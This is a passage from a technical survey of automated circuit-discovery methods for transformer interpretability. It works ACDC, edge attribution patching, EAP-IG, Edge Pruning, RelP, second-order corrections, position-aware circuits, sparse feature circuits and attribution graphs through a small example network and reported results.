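For the small network, Y = f1(A) + A, we can use the distance between Y and its reference value of 12. The reference input is again x = 1 and the counterfactual input is x = 2. With τ = 8, ACDC makes six tests:

| Edge tested | Y with the edge patched | Distance from 12 | Increase | Decision |
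| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f1 → Y | 36 + 3 = 39 | 27 | 27 | keep |
| A → Y | 9 + 6 = 15 | 3 | 3 | delete |
| A → f1 | 36 + 6 = 42 | 30 | 27 | keep |
| f0 → A | 25 + 6 = 31 | 19 | 16 | keep |
| x → A | 16 + 6 = 22 | 10 | 7 | delete |
| x → f0 | 36 + 6 = 42 | 30 | 20 | keep |

The remaining circuit is the single path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y. Its output is 22, which differs from the reference output by 10. This difference can exceed the threshold τ = 8 because τ limits the increase at each step, not the total. In GPT-2 small, ACDC may delete more than 30,000 edges, so many small increases can add up.

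### Why the order of visits matters

Working from the output to the input helps because the algorithm processes a node's outgoing edges before its incoming ones. If it has deleted all the outgoing edges, the incoming edges can't affect the output, so it can delete them too.

ACDC tests the edges into a node in an arbitrary order, but that order can change the result. Suppose τ is 18 in the small network. ACDC treats the first three edges as before. If it then tests f0 → A, the distance increases by 16, so it deletes the edge. Testing x → A next raises the distance from 19 to 30, an increase of 11, so it deletes that edge too. Nothing from the reference input reaches the output any more, and Y is 42. But if ACDC tests x → A first, the distance increases by only 7, so it deletes that edge. Patching f0 → A then adds 20, so ACDC keeps that edge and returns the same path as before.

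The problem is clearer with an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough. ACDC deletes whichever input it tests first, because the second still produces the output, and then it has to keep the second. Reversing the order leaves the other input in the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues work through the model from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. They report one case in their induction experiments where the order changed the results.

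### What ACDC found and what it cost

The best-known result concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number above 17. Researchers had already traced the circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five component types that the earlier study described.

This is good precision, but the manual circuit, as Conmy and colleagues reconstructed it, has 262 edges, so the run found only about a quarter of them. The run also used a single threshold, and its metric was the difference in probability between correct and incorrect numbers. To compare methods across all thresholds, the researchers measured how well each method separated edges inside the manual circuit from edges outside it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. On this task, ACDC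 scored only 0.461 with the probability-difference metric and 0.853 with the KL divergence.

ACDC's results also depended heavily on the replacement values. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it recovered the exact circuits when it replaced values with zero, but did poorly with values from another input. On a task of completing Python documentation, zeros gave much worse results than values from another input.

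That last task also shows why agreement with a manual circuit is a limited test. Earlier researchers had proposed 37 connections in a four-layer model but couldn't test them because they lacked software to edit single edges. ACDC found a very similar circuit with 34 edges, but neither circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. On average, the full model's logit for the right answer was 0.48 higher than its logit for a wrong one, while the right answer's logit was 1.6 lower in the manual circuit and 1.7 lower in ACDC's.

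ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. In one run on the indirect-object task, it kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. It recovered the negative name movers only at a threshold about fourteen times lower, where it also kept several heads that aren't in the original circuit.

The nine-head run took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor, using 50 sentences and a simpler graph with one input per head instead of three. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of model runs grows at most with the square of the number of nodes, but that is still too slow for a model with millions of edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), a later paper from the same line of work, describes this growth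 as exponential, which doesn't fit the algorithm.

### Estimating all the edges at once

Syed and colleagues replaced the separate runs with an estimate from gradients. They applied attribution patching, which Neel Nanda had proposed for nodes, to edges.

Let L be the metric, such as a logit difference, and let e be the value that an edge carries in the reference run. If the edge carries e′ instead, the first-order approximation is

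L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e.

In a transformer, the sender's output is one term in the sum that the receiver reads. If this term changes by some amount, the sum changes by the same amount. The gradient for the edge is therefore the gradient at the receiver's input, whichever sender the edge comes from. With z(u) and z′(u) for the output of sender u on the reference and counterfactual inputs, the score is

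score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (gradient of L at the input of v).

One forward pass on each input in the pair gives every sender's two outputs, and one backward pass from the reference run gives the gradient at every input slot. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 144 · 3 + 12 + 1 = 445 input slots, so 157 output differences and 445 gradients are enough to calculate all 32,491 scores. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of inputs, sort the edges by absolute score, and keep the top k. They call the method edge attribution patching (EAP). In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) timed it at 1.6 seconds for GPT-2 small with 100 examples.

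In the small network, A changes from 3 to 6. The gradient at the input of f1 is 2 · 3 = 6, so the estimate for f1's use of A is 3 · 6 = 18, while the true effect is 27. Y adds A directly, so the gradient for this use is 1 and the estimate is 3, which is exact.

The gradient at node A is the sum of the gradients for its two uses, 6 + 1 = 7, so the node's score is 3 · 7 = 21. This is the sum of the two edge scores, 18 and 3, which cannot be recovered from the node's score alone.

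A node score loses more information when the node's uses oppose each other. If the output were Y = f1(A) − 6A, the edge scores would be 18 and −18, and the node would score 0. A researcher who ranked nodes by score would discard A, even though changing either use alone has a large effect. Wang and colleagues had found two such heads in GPT-2 small, with opposite effects through the keys and values of later heads.

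Backpropagation normally sums the gradients from all uses of a value, so the program has to read each gradient before they are summed. It can do this in TransformerLens because the residual stream is split into separate copies, and the gradient at each copy belongs to one input slot.

### A poor estimate that ranks edges well

EAP separated the manual circuit's edges from the others better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the manual circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

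Syed and colleagues found that EAP did well even though its estimates weren't extremely accurate. On the Python documentation task, a straight-line fit between the edges' estimated and true effects had an R² of only 0.27, so it explained about a quarter of the variation. For the outlying edges they examined, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as they moved the edge's value towards the counterfactual one, so the initial gradient overestimated the full change.

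In the small network, whether the gradient underestimates or overestimates an effect depends on which input is the reference. When A changes from 3 to 6, the gradient underestimates the effect of f1's use of A because f1 gets steeper. When A changes from 6 to 3, the gradient at the start is 12, so the estimate is −36 instead of −27.

A ranking can be useful even if its scores are inaccurate, as long as the important edges stay near the top. EAP also scores every edge in the unmodified model, so its results don't depend on the order of the tests. But the comparison with ACDC uses circuits that researchers found manually as the standard, and these contain mistakes and omissions. It shows that EAP finds many of the same edges, but not that its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. On the documentation task, running EAP and then ACDC on the remaining edges gave better results than EAP alone,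 and Syed and colleagues recommend this combination.

EAP can't use the KL divergence from the unmodified model as its metric. In the reference run this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. The method needs a metric such as the logit difference, which requires the experimenter to choose the answers to compare.

### Averaging the gradient between the two inputs

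A similar problem arises wherever a function is nearly flat at the reference input. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 5 higher than the second's. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.993. If the counterfactual input reverses the difference to −5, the weight drops to 0.007, a change of −0.987. But the gradient at the starting point is only 0.0066, so the estimate is −10 · 0.0066, or about −0.07, which greatly understates the effect of moving nearly all of the head's attention to the other position.

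Integrated gradients, an older method for explaining neural networks, addresses this by averaging the gradient over all points between the two inputs. For f1 in the small network, the gradient rises from 6 at A = 3 to 12 at A = 6 and averages 9, so the estimate is 3 · 9 = 27, which is the true effect. The direct use has the same gradient everywhere, so its score is still 3. The averaged gradient also gives the exact change in the softmax example.

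Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov applied this to edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, under the name EAP-IG. They mix the embeddings of the two inputs in several proportions, run the model forwards and backwards on each mixture, and average the gradient at every input slot. The score is again the change in the sender's output times this average:

score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (average gradient at the input of v over m mixtures).

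The number and placement of the mixtures affect the estimate. With five mixtures at x = 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2, the average gradient in the small network is 9.6, and the estimate is 28.8. More mixtures bring the estimate closer to 27. The method takes m forward and backward passes, regardless of the number of edges. On GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang measured 4.9 seconds, about three times as long as EAP. EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence, because its gradient is generally not zero away from the reference input.

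Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's, although both methods' circuits shared many nodes with those from earlier patching experiments. In six later comparisons by Zhang and Wang, EAP-IG's circuits recovered more of the model's performance every time. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, for example, EAP-IG scored 1.83 and EAP scored 1.19. But the circuits often scored above 1, which means they did better than the full model. On a measure that penalises deviations in either direction, EAP-IG beat EAP in only three of the six comparisons.

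Averaging corrects the error from using a single gradient, but EAP-IG also changes the question. As it moves from one input to the other, every value in the network changes at once. The score for one edge therefore includes interactions with the other edges. This makes no difference in the small network, where Y adds its inputs. In the version that multiplies them, Y = f1(A) · A, it does:

| | Use of A by f1 | Direct use of A by Y | Sum |
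| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true effect, other use unchanged | 81 | 27 | 108 |
| EAP | 54 | 27 | 81 |
| integrated gradients, one use changing | 81 | 27 | 108 |
| EAP-IG, everything changing | 126 | 63 | 189 |

EAP-IG's scores add up to 189, the effect of changing A as a whole, because the method divides the interaction of 81 between the two uses, giving 45 to f1's use and 36 to the direct use. This is a reasonable way to divide a total effect, but neither score gives the effect of patching only that edge. Estimating the isolated effects would require averaging the gradient separately for each edge, which takes even more computation than patching the edges one by one.

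### Learning which edges to keep together

ACDC and EAP both evaluate edges one at a time, which can give misleading results when edges interact. In the earlier cancellation example, where f0(x) was close to −x, ACDC keeps both edges and EAP may rank both highly, although patching them together changes almost nothing.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of edges as one optimisation problem. In the rule for patching any number of edges, i was 1 for an edge that stays and 0 for a patched one. Edge Pruning makes i a mask that can take any value from 0 to 1 during training, so the edge carries a mixture of its original and patched values. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once while the model's weights stay fixed. The training objective penalises both the distance from the full model's predictions and the number of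 edges kept. After training, the researchers round each mask to 0 or 1.

Conmy and colleagues had tested a similar method that learned masks for nodes and then kept all the edges between the surviving nodes. With a mask for each edge, the optimisation can remove one use of a node and keep another. It can also remove a pair of edges whose contributions cancel, such as f0(x) and x. If both masks fall together from 1 to 0, their masked sum stays near zero throughout.

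On standard tasks in GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits that were as faithful to the full model as those from earlier methods but had less than half as many edges. They also recovered the exact circuits of two compiled transformers. The largest model they studied, CodeLlama-13B, has over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They compared how it solves a task from written instructions and from examples in the prompt, and found two circuits that left out more than 99.96% of the edges but matched the full model's performance. The model has 40 layers of 40 heads, which gives about 3.9 million edges when counted the same way as for GPT-2, so each circuit kept fewer than 1,600.

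Learning the masks takes many training steps for each task, whereas EAP needs three passes per pair of inputs. The learned masks also give only one sufficient set of edges, and other sets might do equally well. In an OR gate, the penalty on the number of edges favours keeping one input and discarding the other, so joint optimisation doesn't solve the completeness problem. Gradient descent may also settle on a set that isn't the smallest.

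### Relevance patching

Several later methods again score edges or nodes individually and try to improve the estimate. Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP) in 2025. It keeps the change in the sender's output but replaces the gradient. Li and Subramani (2026) write in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that the replacement comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the model's output backwards over the components while keeping the total the same from one layer to the next.

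For a function with a single input, keeping the total the same leaves only one possible multiplier, the output divided by the input. This can help with GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's MLPs, which is almost flat near −0.75. If an input changes from −0.75 to 1.25, the gradient at −0.75 gives an estimated change of about 0.002, but the true change is 1.29. Using the ratio of output to input at −0.75, which is 0.23, gives an estimate of 0.45. This is still too low, but it is no longer close to zero.

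Jafari and colleagues measured how well estimated effects correlated with true effects for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the indirect-object task. The correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Like EAP, RelP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

RelP therefore reduces the error from a gradient that is unusually small or large at the reference input. It still uses a single multiplier from the reference run, so it can't account for how a function changes between the reference and counterfactual values. For f1 in the small network, the ratio is 9/3 = 3, and the estimate for its use of A is 3 · 3 = 9. This is further from the actual effect of 27 than EAP's estimate of 18, so keeping the total the same from layer to layer doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of a patch.

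RelP and EAP-IG also give quite different rankings. Li and Subramani compared them on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, scoring whole heads and MLPs. The two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The circuits they selected for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%. In these experiments, the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did, so at least one of the methods must be a poor guide to which components matter for a given task.

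### Adding a second-order term

Zhang and Wang keep the gradient and add the next term of the approximation. Let δ be the change in the value, g the gradient, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. The estimate becomes

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

For f1's use of A, the second derivative is 2, so the new term is ½ · 2 · 3² = 9. The corrected estimate is 18 + 9 = 27, which is exact because f1 is quadratic. If f1 were a³ instead, the true effect would be 216 − 27 = 189. The gradient alone would give 81 and the correction would add 81, leaving an error of 27 from the cubic term, which the new approximation omits.

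A second backward pass computes the product Hδ without forming the full matrix H, so the correction takes about three times as much computation as attribution patching. The derivatives must describe the whole network after the patched value, not only the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using only the component's curvature gave errors above 750%.

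A large correction also suggests that the first-order estimate may be inaccurate. Zhang and Wang divide the correction by the first-order estimate and call the result a reliability score. In the small network, the score is 9/18 = 0.5 for f1's use of A and 0 for the direct use. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate, so the score is more useful for deciding what to recheck than for rejecting results.

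Their example from GPT-2 small is head 4.11, which Wang and colleagues had identified as a previous-token head, though Zhang and Wang describe it as a duplicate-token head. Patching it had an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of any head. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit of the 20 top-ranked heads would have left it out. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

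Across models, Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, relative to the range of effects over all heads. They also tested a version that divides δ into five steps and applies the correction at each step.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
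| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In the last row, a single correction more than doubled the error. The change δ was so large that the derivatives at the starting point poorly predicted its full effect, and the estimate overshot. Taking smaller steps helps because the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps. In the a³ example, three steps reduce the error from 27 to 3.

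The result for Gemma is harder to explain. Averaging the gradient separately for each head should approach the true effect, but with ten points it also left an error of 40.6%. Either the effect changes very unevenly between the two values, or part of the error comes from another source that neither method corrects.

Most of these tests scored heads, but Zhang and Wang also calculated corrected scores for single edges in six combinations of model and task. In five of them, the five-step version gave better circuits than EAP and EAP-IG on both measures of performance. In the sixth, the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG recovered more of the performance and EAP deviated less from the full model.

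The correction estimates the effect of changing only one value. In the network that multiplies its inputs, it gives the correct isolated effects of 81 and 27, but their sum still omits the interaction of 81. Estimating the interactions would require a term for every pair of components, and Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because their number grows with the square of the number of components.

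### Doing without a counterfactual input

All of these scores depend on the counterfactual input, which determines the change in the sender's output. A different counterfactual input can produce a different circuit for the same task. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence by using only gradients from ordinary prompts.

The method uses 100 examples of a task, with five paraphrases of each. For every prompt, it computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, then averages over each example's paraphrases so that differences in wording partly cancel. It treats a layer's attention heads as one block and its MLP as another. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions of each block's gradients across all the examples, and the method keeps enough of them to cover 95% of the gradients' total squared size. A head or MLP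 matrix scores highly if it contributes strongly to these directions, relative to its number of weights, and if the block's gradients point in similar directions on different examples.

They tested this method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. To compare rankings, they patched the highest-ranked heads first and measured how quickly the model's performance fell. The method did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better when they patched only a few heads. On the indirect-object task, its ten highest-ranked heads were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, as were EAP-IG's. Simpler rankings by the size or direction of the same gradients did worse on the six tasks in the main comparison.

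The method searches without a counterfactual input, but Zhang and colleagues still patch in values from paired prompts during evaluation. The experimenter also still has to choose which right and wrong answers the loss compares. Because the method uses gradients at the original prompts, it doesn't estimate the effect of any particular replacement.

It also loses the distinction between different uses of a component's output. In GPT-2 small, it ranks 168 units: 144 heads and two weight matrices for each of the 12 MLPs. The gradient for a head's weights adds up the effects of every later use of the head's output, just as the gradient of 7 at A combined 6 and 1. The ranking can therefore show that a head is important, but not which later components make it important.

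## Naming uses by token position and by feature, 2024–2026

An edge between two components can still cover many separate uses. A transformer runs every head and MLP once at each token position, so on a 12-token prompt, the edge from a head to a later MLP carries 12 vectors, one per position. Each vector can also hold several pieces of information, such as a noun's meaning and whether it is plural, and the MLP may respond to only one of them. Researchers have since divided edges by position and by content.

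### A node for each position

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give every component a separate node at each token position. The familiar edges through the residual stream then connect nodes at the same position, with three edges from each writer into each later head. But heads also move information between positions, so the graph needs edges for that too. These crossing edges connect the nodes of one head at different positions. For a head at position t that attends to position t′, there are three:

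- The value edge carries the value vector from t′.
- The key edge carries the key vector from t′.
- The query edge carries the query vector from t, but only for its comparison with the key at t′.

Patching a query edge therefore changes one attention score and leaves the query's comparisons with other keys as they were.

In GPT-2 small, a 12-token prompt gives 12 · 32,491 = 389,892 ordinary edges. Each of the 144 heads also has 78 pairs of positions, counting each position paired with itself, which adds 3 · 144 · 78 = 33,696 crossing edges. The total is about 424,000. Haklay and colleagues report an average of about 593,000 edges for their longer indirect-object prompts, and 25.7 million for the same task in Llama-3-8B.

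They score ordinary edges with the gradient method of Syed and colleagues. For a crossing edge, they replace the one vector, calculate the head's new output z\* exactly, and use the gradient only for what happens afterwards:

score = (z\* − z) · (gradient of L at the head's output at position t).

The score therefore includes the whole change in the attention weights, even where the softmax is nearly flat and a gradient would predict almost no change.

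### How a sum over positions hides an effect

Methods that ignore position usually add up an edge's scores at all positions. Haklay and colleagues illustrate two ways in which this can go wrong, each with three edges and two positions:

| Example | Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cancellation | a | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| | b | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | c | −10 | 12 | 2 |
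| overestimation | a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | b | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| | c | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In the cancellation example, edge a has by far the largest effects but comes last in the ranking. In the other example, edge a again has the largest single effect, but b and c rank above it because they have moderate effects at both positions.

The sum is a reasonable estimate of the effect of patching the edge at every position at once, but it can't show what the edge does at any one position. Similarly, a node's score can't show what each of the node's uses does when those uses oppose each other.

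To see how often this matters, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, first by adding up absolute scores, so that nothing could cancel, and then by letting scores cancel across the positions of a prompt before taking absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when the same method was applied to different samples of the data. A similar comparison for overestimation, which used each edge's largest score at any position, gave 17.5% against 3.6%. How scores are combined across positions therefore changes the ranking much more than sampling noise does, although these figures don't show which ranking is better.

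### Aligning prompts of different lengths

Scores for single positions are noisy, so researchers average them over many prompts. But the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore write a schema for each dataset that divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. For example, the span labelled "Subject" could be "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague", which has more tokens, in another prompt.

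The spans define a smaller graph with one position per span. An edge's score in this graph is the sum of the scores of the token-level edges it stands for, averaged over the prompts. To test a circuit on a prompt, the experimenter translates the circuit's edges back into token-level edges and patches all other token-level edges.

Scores can still cancel within a span, so the choice of spans matters. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas for prompts about the start and end years of an event. It put all four digits of the start year into one span, whereas the human schema separated the first two from the last two, which the task depends on. Circuits from the coarser schema were less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at large ones. When the researchers also marked the tokens that most influenced the model being studied, Claude separated the digits as the human schema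 had.

A schema also requires the spans to appear in the same order in every prompt. Indirect-object prompts that begin "Mary and John" and those that begin "John and Mary" therefore needed separate schemas and circuits.

Haklay and colleagues compared circuits with and without positions on three tasks, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. The tasks were indirect objects, the two-digit years, and a set of sentences in which Llama-3-8B follows gender stereotypes when resolving pronouns. They measured how often each circuit predicted the same next token as the full model. On every task, the positional circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than the circuits without positions, and for the years the difference was orders of magnitude.

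Part of this advantage comes from how edges are counted. A circuit that ignores position has to include an edge at every position, so on a 12-token prompt, a connection that matters at only one position adds at least 12 edges to the count. But the larger count also reflects a lack of precision, because the circuit includes the connection at positions where it may do nothing.

### Features as senders and receivers

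Separating positions still leaves a whole vector on each edge. To separate what the vector contains, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = b + Σ fᵢ vᵢ + ε.

Each direction vᵢ is a feature, and its activation fᵢ is zero on most inputs. The vector b is constant, and ε is the part the SAE does not reconstruct. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns.

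Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat each of these features at each token position as a node in the model's computation graph. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The error ε, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance, is also a node, so the sum is exact and the model's output is unchanged.

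They estimate each node's effect with a gradient and discard nodes below a threshold. A similar linear approximation then gives the effect of one feature u on another feature d, and through it on the metric L:

score(u → d) = (u′ − u) · (direct effect of u on d) · (gradient of L at d).

The middle factor is also a gradient, but an ordinary gradient would count every route from u to d, including those through other features. To get the direct effect, we have to either treat the features in between as constants during the backward pass or subtract the routes through them afterwards. In the small network at x = 1, the gradient of Y with respect to A is 7, but treating f1 as a constant leaves only the direct effect of 1.

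Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Fewer than 100 feature and error nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model.

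One of their circuits handles sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". It has two routes. In one, features that detect the subject's number directly promote the matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help carry the number to the end of the clause. This account is more specific than a list of heads could be, but the circuit's 86 nodes recovered only 21% of the model's performance.

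Naming features also made editing more precise. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender always predicted the profession. A person then looked through the classifier's circuit and removed the features that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while their best reported result using neurons was 75.5%.

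All these results concern nodes. Haklay and colleagues object that Marks and colleagues never measured the faithfulness of their edges, and that some of those edges join features that aren't directly connected in the computation graph. When prompts don't share a template, Marks and colleagues sum the effects of a feature or edge over all positions, so positive and negative effects can again cancel.

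### Making the direct edges linear

The middle factor in Marks and colleagues' score is only approximate when an MLP lies between two features, because the MLP's gradient changes with its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) removes this error by rewriting the model so that one feature's direct effect on another is linear.

They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features take over the MLP's computation instead of describing the result. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

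features at layer k = JumpReLU(encoder · stream at layer k)
MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ Σ over k ≤ ℓ of (decoder from k to ℓ) · (features at layer k).

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the rewritten model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. To match the original on a particular prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and hold the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values in the original model. The rewritten model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

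The only nonlinear step left is the JumpReLU inside each feature. Between the output of one feature and the input of another, there are only additions and fixed linear maps. An attribution graph draws these connections for one prompt, with features, token embeddings, errors and output logits as its nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)
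w(s → t) = Σ over ℓ of dec(s, ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ → t) · enc(t).

Here a(s) is the activation of the source, dec(s, ℓ) is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and enc(t) is the direction the target reads. J(ℓ → t) is the linear map from the stream at layer ℓ and the source's position to the stream at the target's layer and position, through skip connections and attention heads with fixed weights. The sum covers every layer from the source's up to the one before the target's. Routes through other features don't count, because the backward pass treats every MLP output as a constant. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to the input to its JumpReLU.

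*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined transcoders with fixed attention weights to get a graph that is exactly linear for a given input.

Suppose a source feature has an activation of 4, and a single head carries its output to the target's position with an attention weight of 0.5. If the decoder, the head's linear map and the encoder together multiply the signal by 6, then w is 0.5 · 6 = 3 and the edge has a weight of 12. Setting the source to zero would lower the target's input by 12 if nothing else changed. An edge weight is therefore measured relative to the feature's absence, unlike the edge scores in the previous section, which are based on the difference between two inputs.

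Each edge also merges several uses that a graph of heads would keep separate. Its weight is the sum of the source's contributions across all the layers it writes to and all the routes through different heads. If one head contributed 15 and another −3, the graph would show a single edge of 12.

### What the fixed attention weights leave out

Suppose the source's activation doubles to 8. The graph predicts a contribution of 8 · 0.5 · 6 = 24. But if the source feature also raises the head's attention weight from 0.5 to 0.9, the true contribution is 8 · 0.9 · 6 = 43.2. The edge misses this increase because it captures what the head moves between positions, but not why the head attends there.

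Ameisen and colleagues show a possible case of this. After the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main routes, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend.

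The rewritten model matches the original on the prompt by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues push the original model's activations in the direction of a feature and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally agree qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

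These are node interventions, and they can also alter attention weights. If the target responds as predicted, the source probably influences it, but the influence may run along a different route from the edge in the graph. It is also hard to check every edge separately, because even after Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

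### Adding attention back

A few months later, Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added this missing information to attribution graphs.

Such an explanation has to take a different form from the edges above. Elhage and colleagues had expanded attention scores into pairs of earlier components. If we write the streams at the two positions as sums of features instead, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

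score = Σ over i, j of (feature i at the query position) · (feature j at the key position) · (a fixed weight for the pair).

If each position has 100 active features, roughly the number Ameisen and colleagues report, every attention score in every head has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features across the two positions. Each term depends on both features, so we can't assign it to an edge from either one alone. The softmax also makes each attention weight depend on the scores for all the other positions. A linear graph can list the pairs that raise a score, but the effect of removing one pair still depends on the rest.

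*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the joint space of queries and keys into a few directions that people can interpret. An attention head gives a token a high score when the features in the query and the key align in these directions.

Anthropic has also tried replacing attention layers with features. In an update on its Transformer Circuits Thread site, it describes multitoken transcoders, which read the stream at every position and predict an attention layer's output. Each feature has its own attention pattern, which is a weighted mixture of the original heads' patterns. The method can therefore separate what a feature moves from what the rest of the head moves, but it takes the original patterns as given.

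*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, by continuing to train a finished model so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report that performance stays close to the original model's and that the attribution graphs have fewer components between features. These graphs describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

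### Splitting the input of an MLP

Transcoders avoid the nonlinearity of an MLP by learning a substitute for it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, keep the original MLP and split its output according to where its input came from. If X is the stream before a layer and attn(X) is the output of the layer's attention heads, then

mlp(attn(X) + X) = mlp(attn(X)) + mlp(X) + C(X).

C(X) is a compensation term. Nonlinear functions need it because their output depends on the combination of inputs, which can't be reproduced by calculating separately for each input. A linear function wouldn't need the term, because its output for a sum of inputs equals the sum of its outputs for each input.

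In the small network at x = 1, f1 receives 2 from f0 and 1 from the skip connection. It returns (2 + 1)² = 9, but squaring the inputs separately gives 2² + 1² = 5, so the compensation term is 4. This is the same 4 that was missing when we added up the effects of the two paths through f1. At x = 2, f1 returns 36 and the separate squares are 16 and 4, so the compensation term is 16. The term varies because it depends on both inputs to f1.

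In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues split each layer into 29 components:

| Component | Number |
| --- | --- |
| the stream passing the layer unchanged | 1 |
| the output of one attention head | 12 |
| the MLP applied to the incoming stream alone | 1 |
| the MLP applied to the output of one head alone | 12 |
| compensation for interactions among the heads | 1 |
| compensation for interactions between the heads and the stream | 1 |
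| bias terms | 1 |

Chen and colleagues call the decomposition lossless, and its 29 components add up to the layer's exact output. The compensation terms are defined as whatever the other components leave over, so the sum would be exact for any function. The paths they study use only those other components, apart from the bias, so no path includes the interactions.

Layer normalisation makes the separate terms harder to interpret. The formula for "the MLP applied to one head" normalises that head's output alone, which scales even a very small contribution up to standard size. The term shows how the MLP would respond if the stream contained only that head's output, which never happens in the model.

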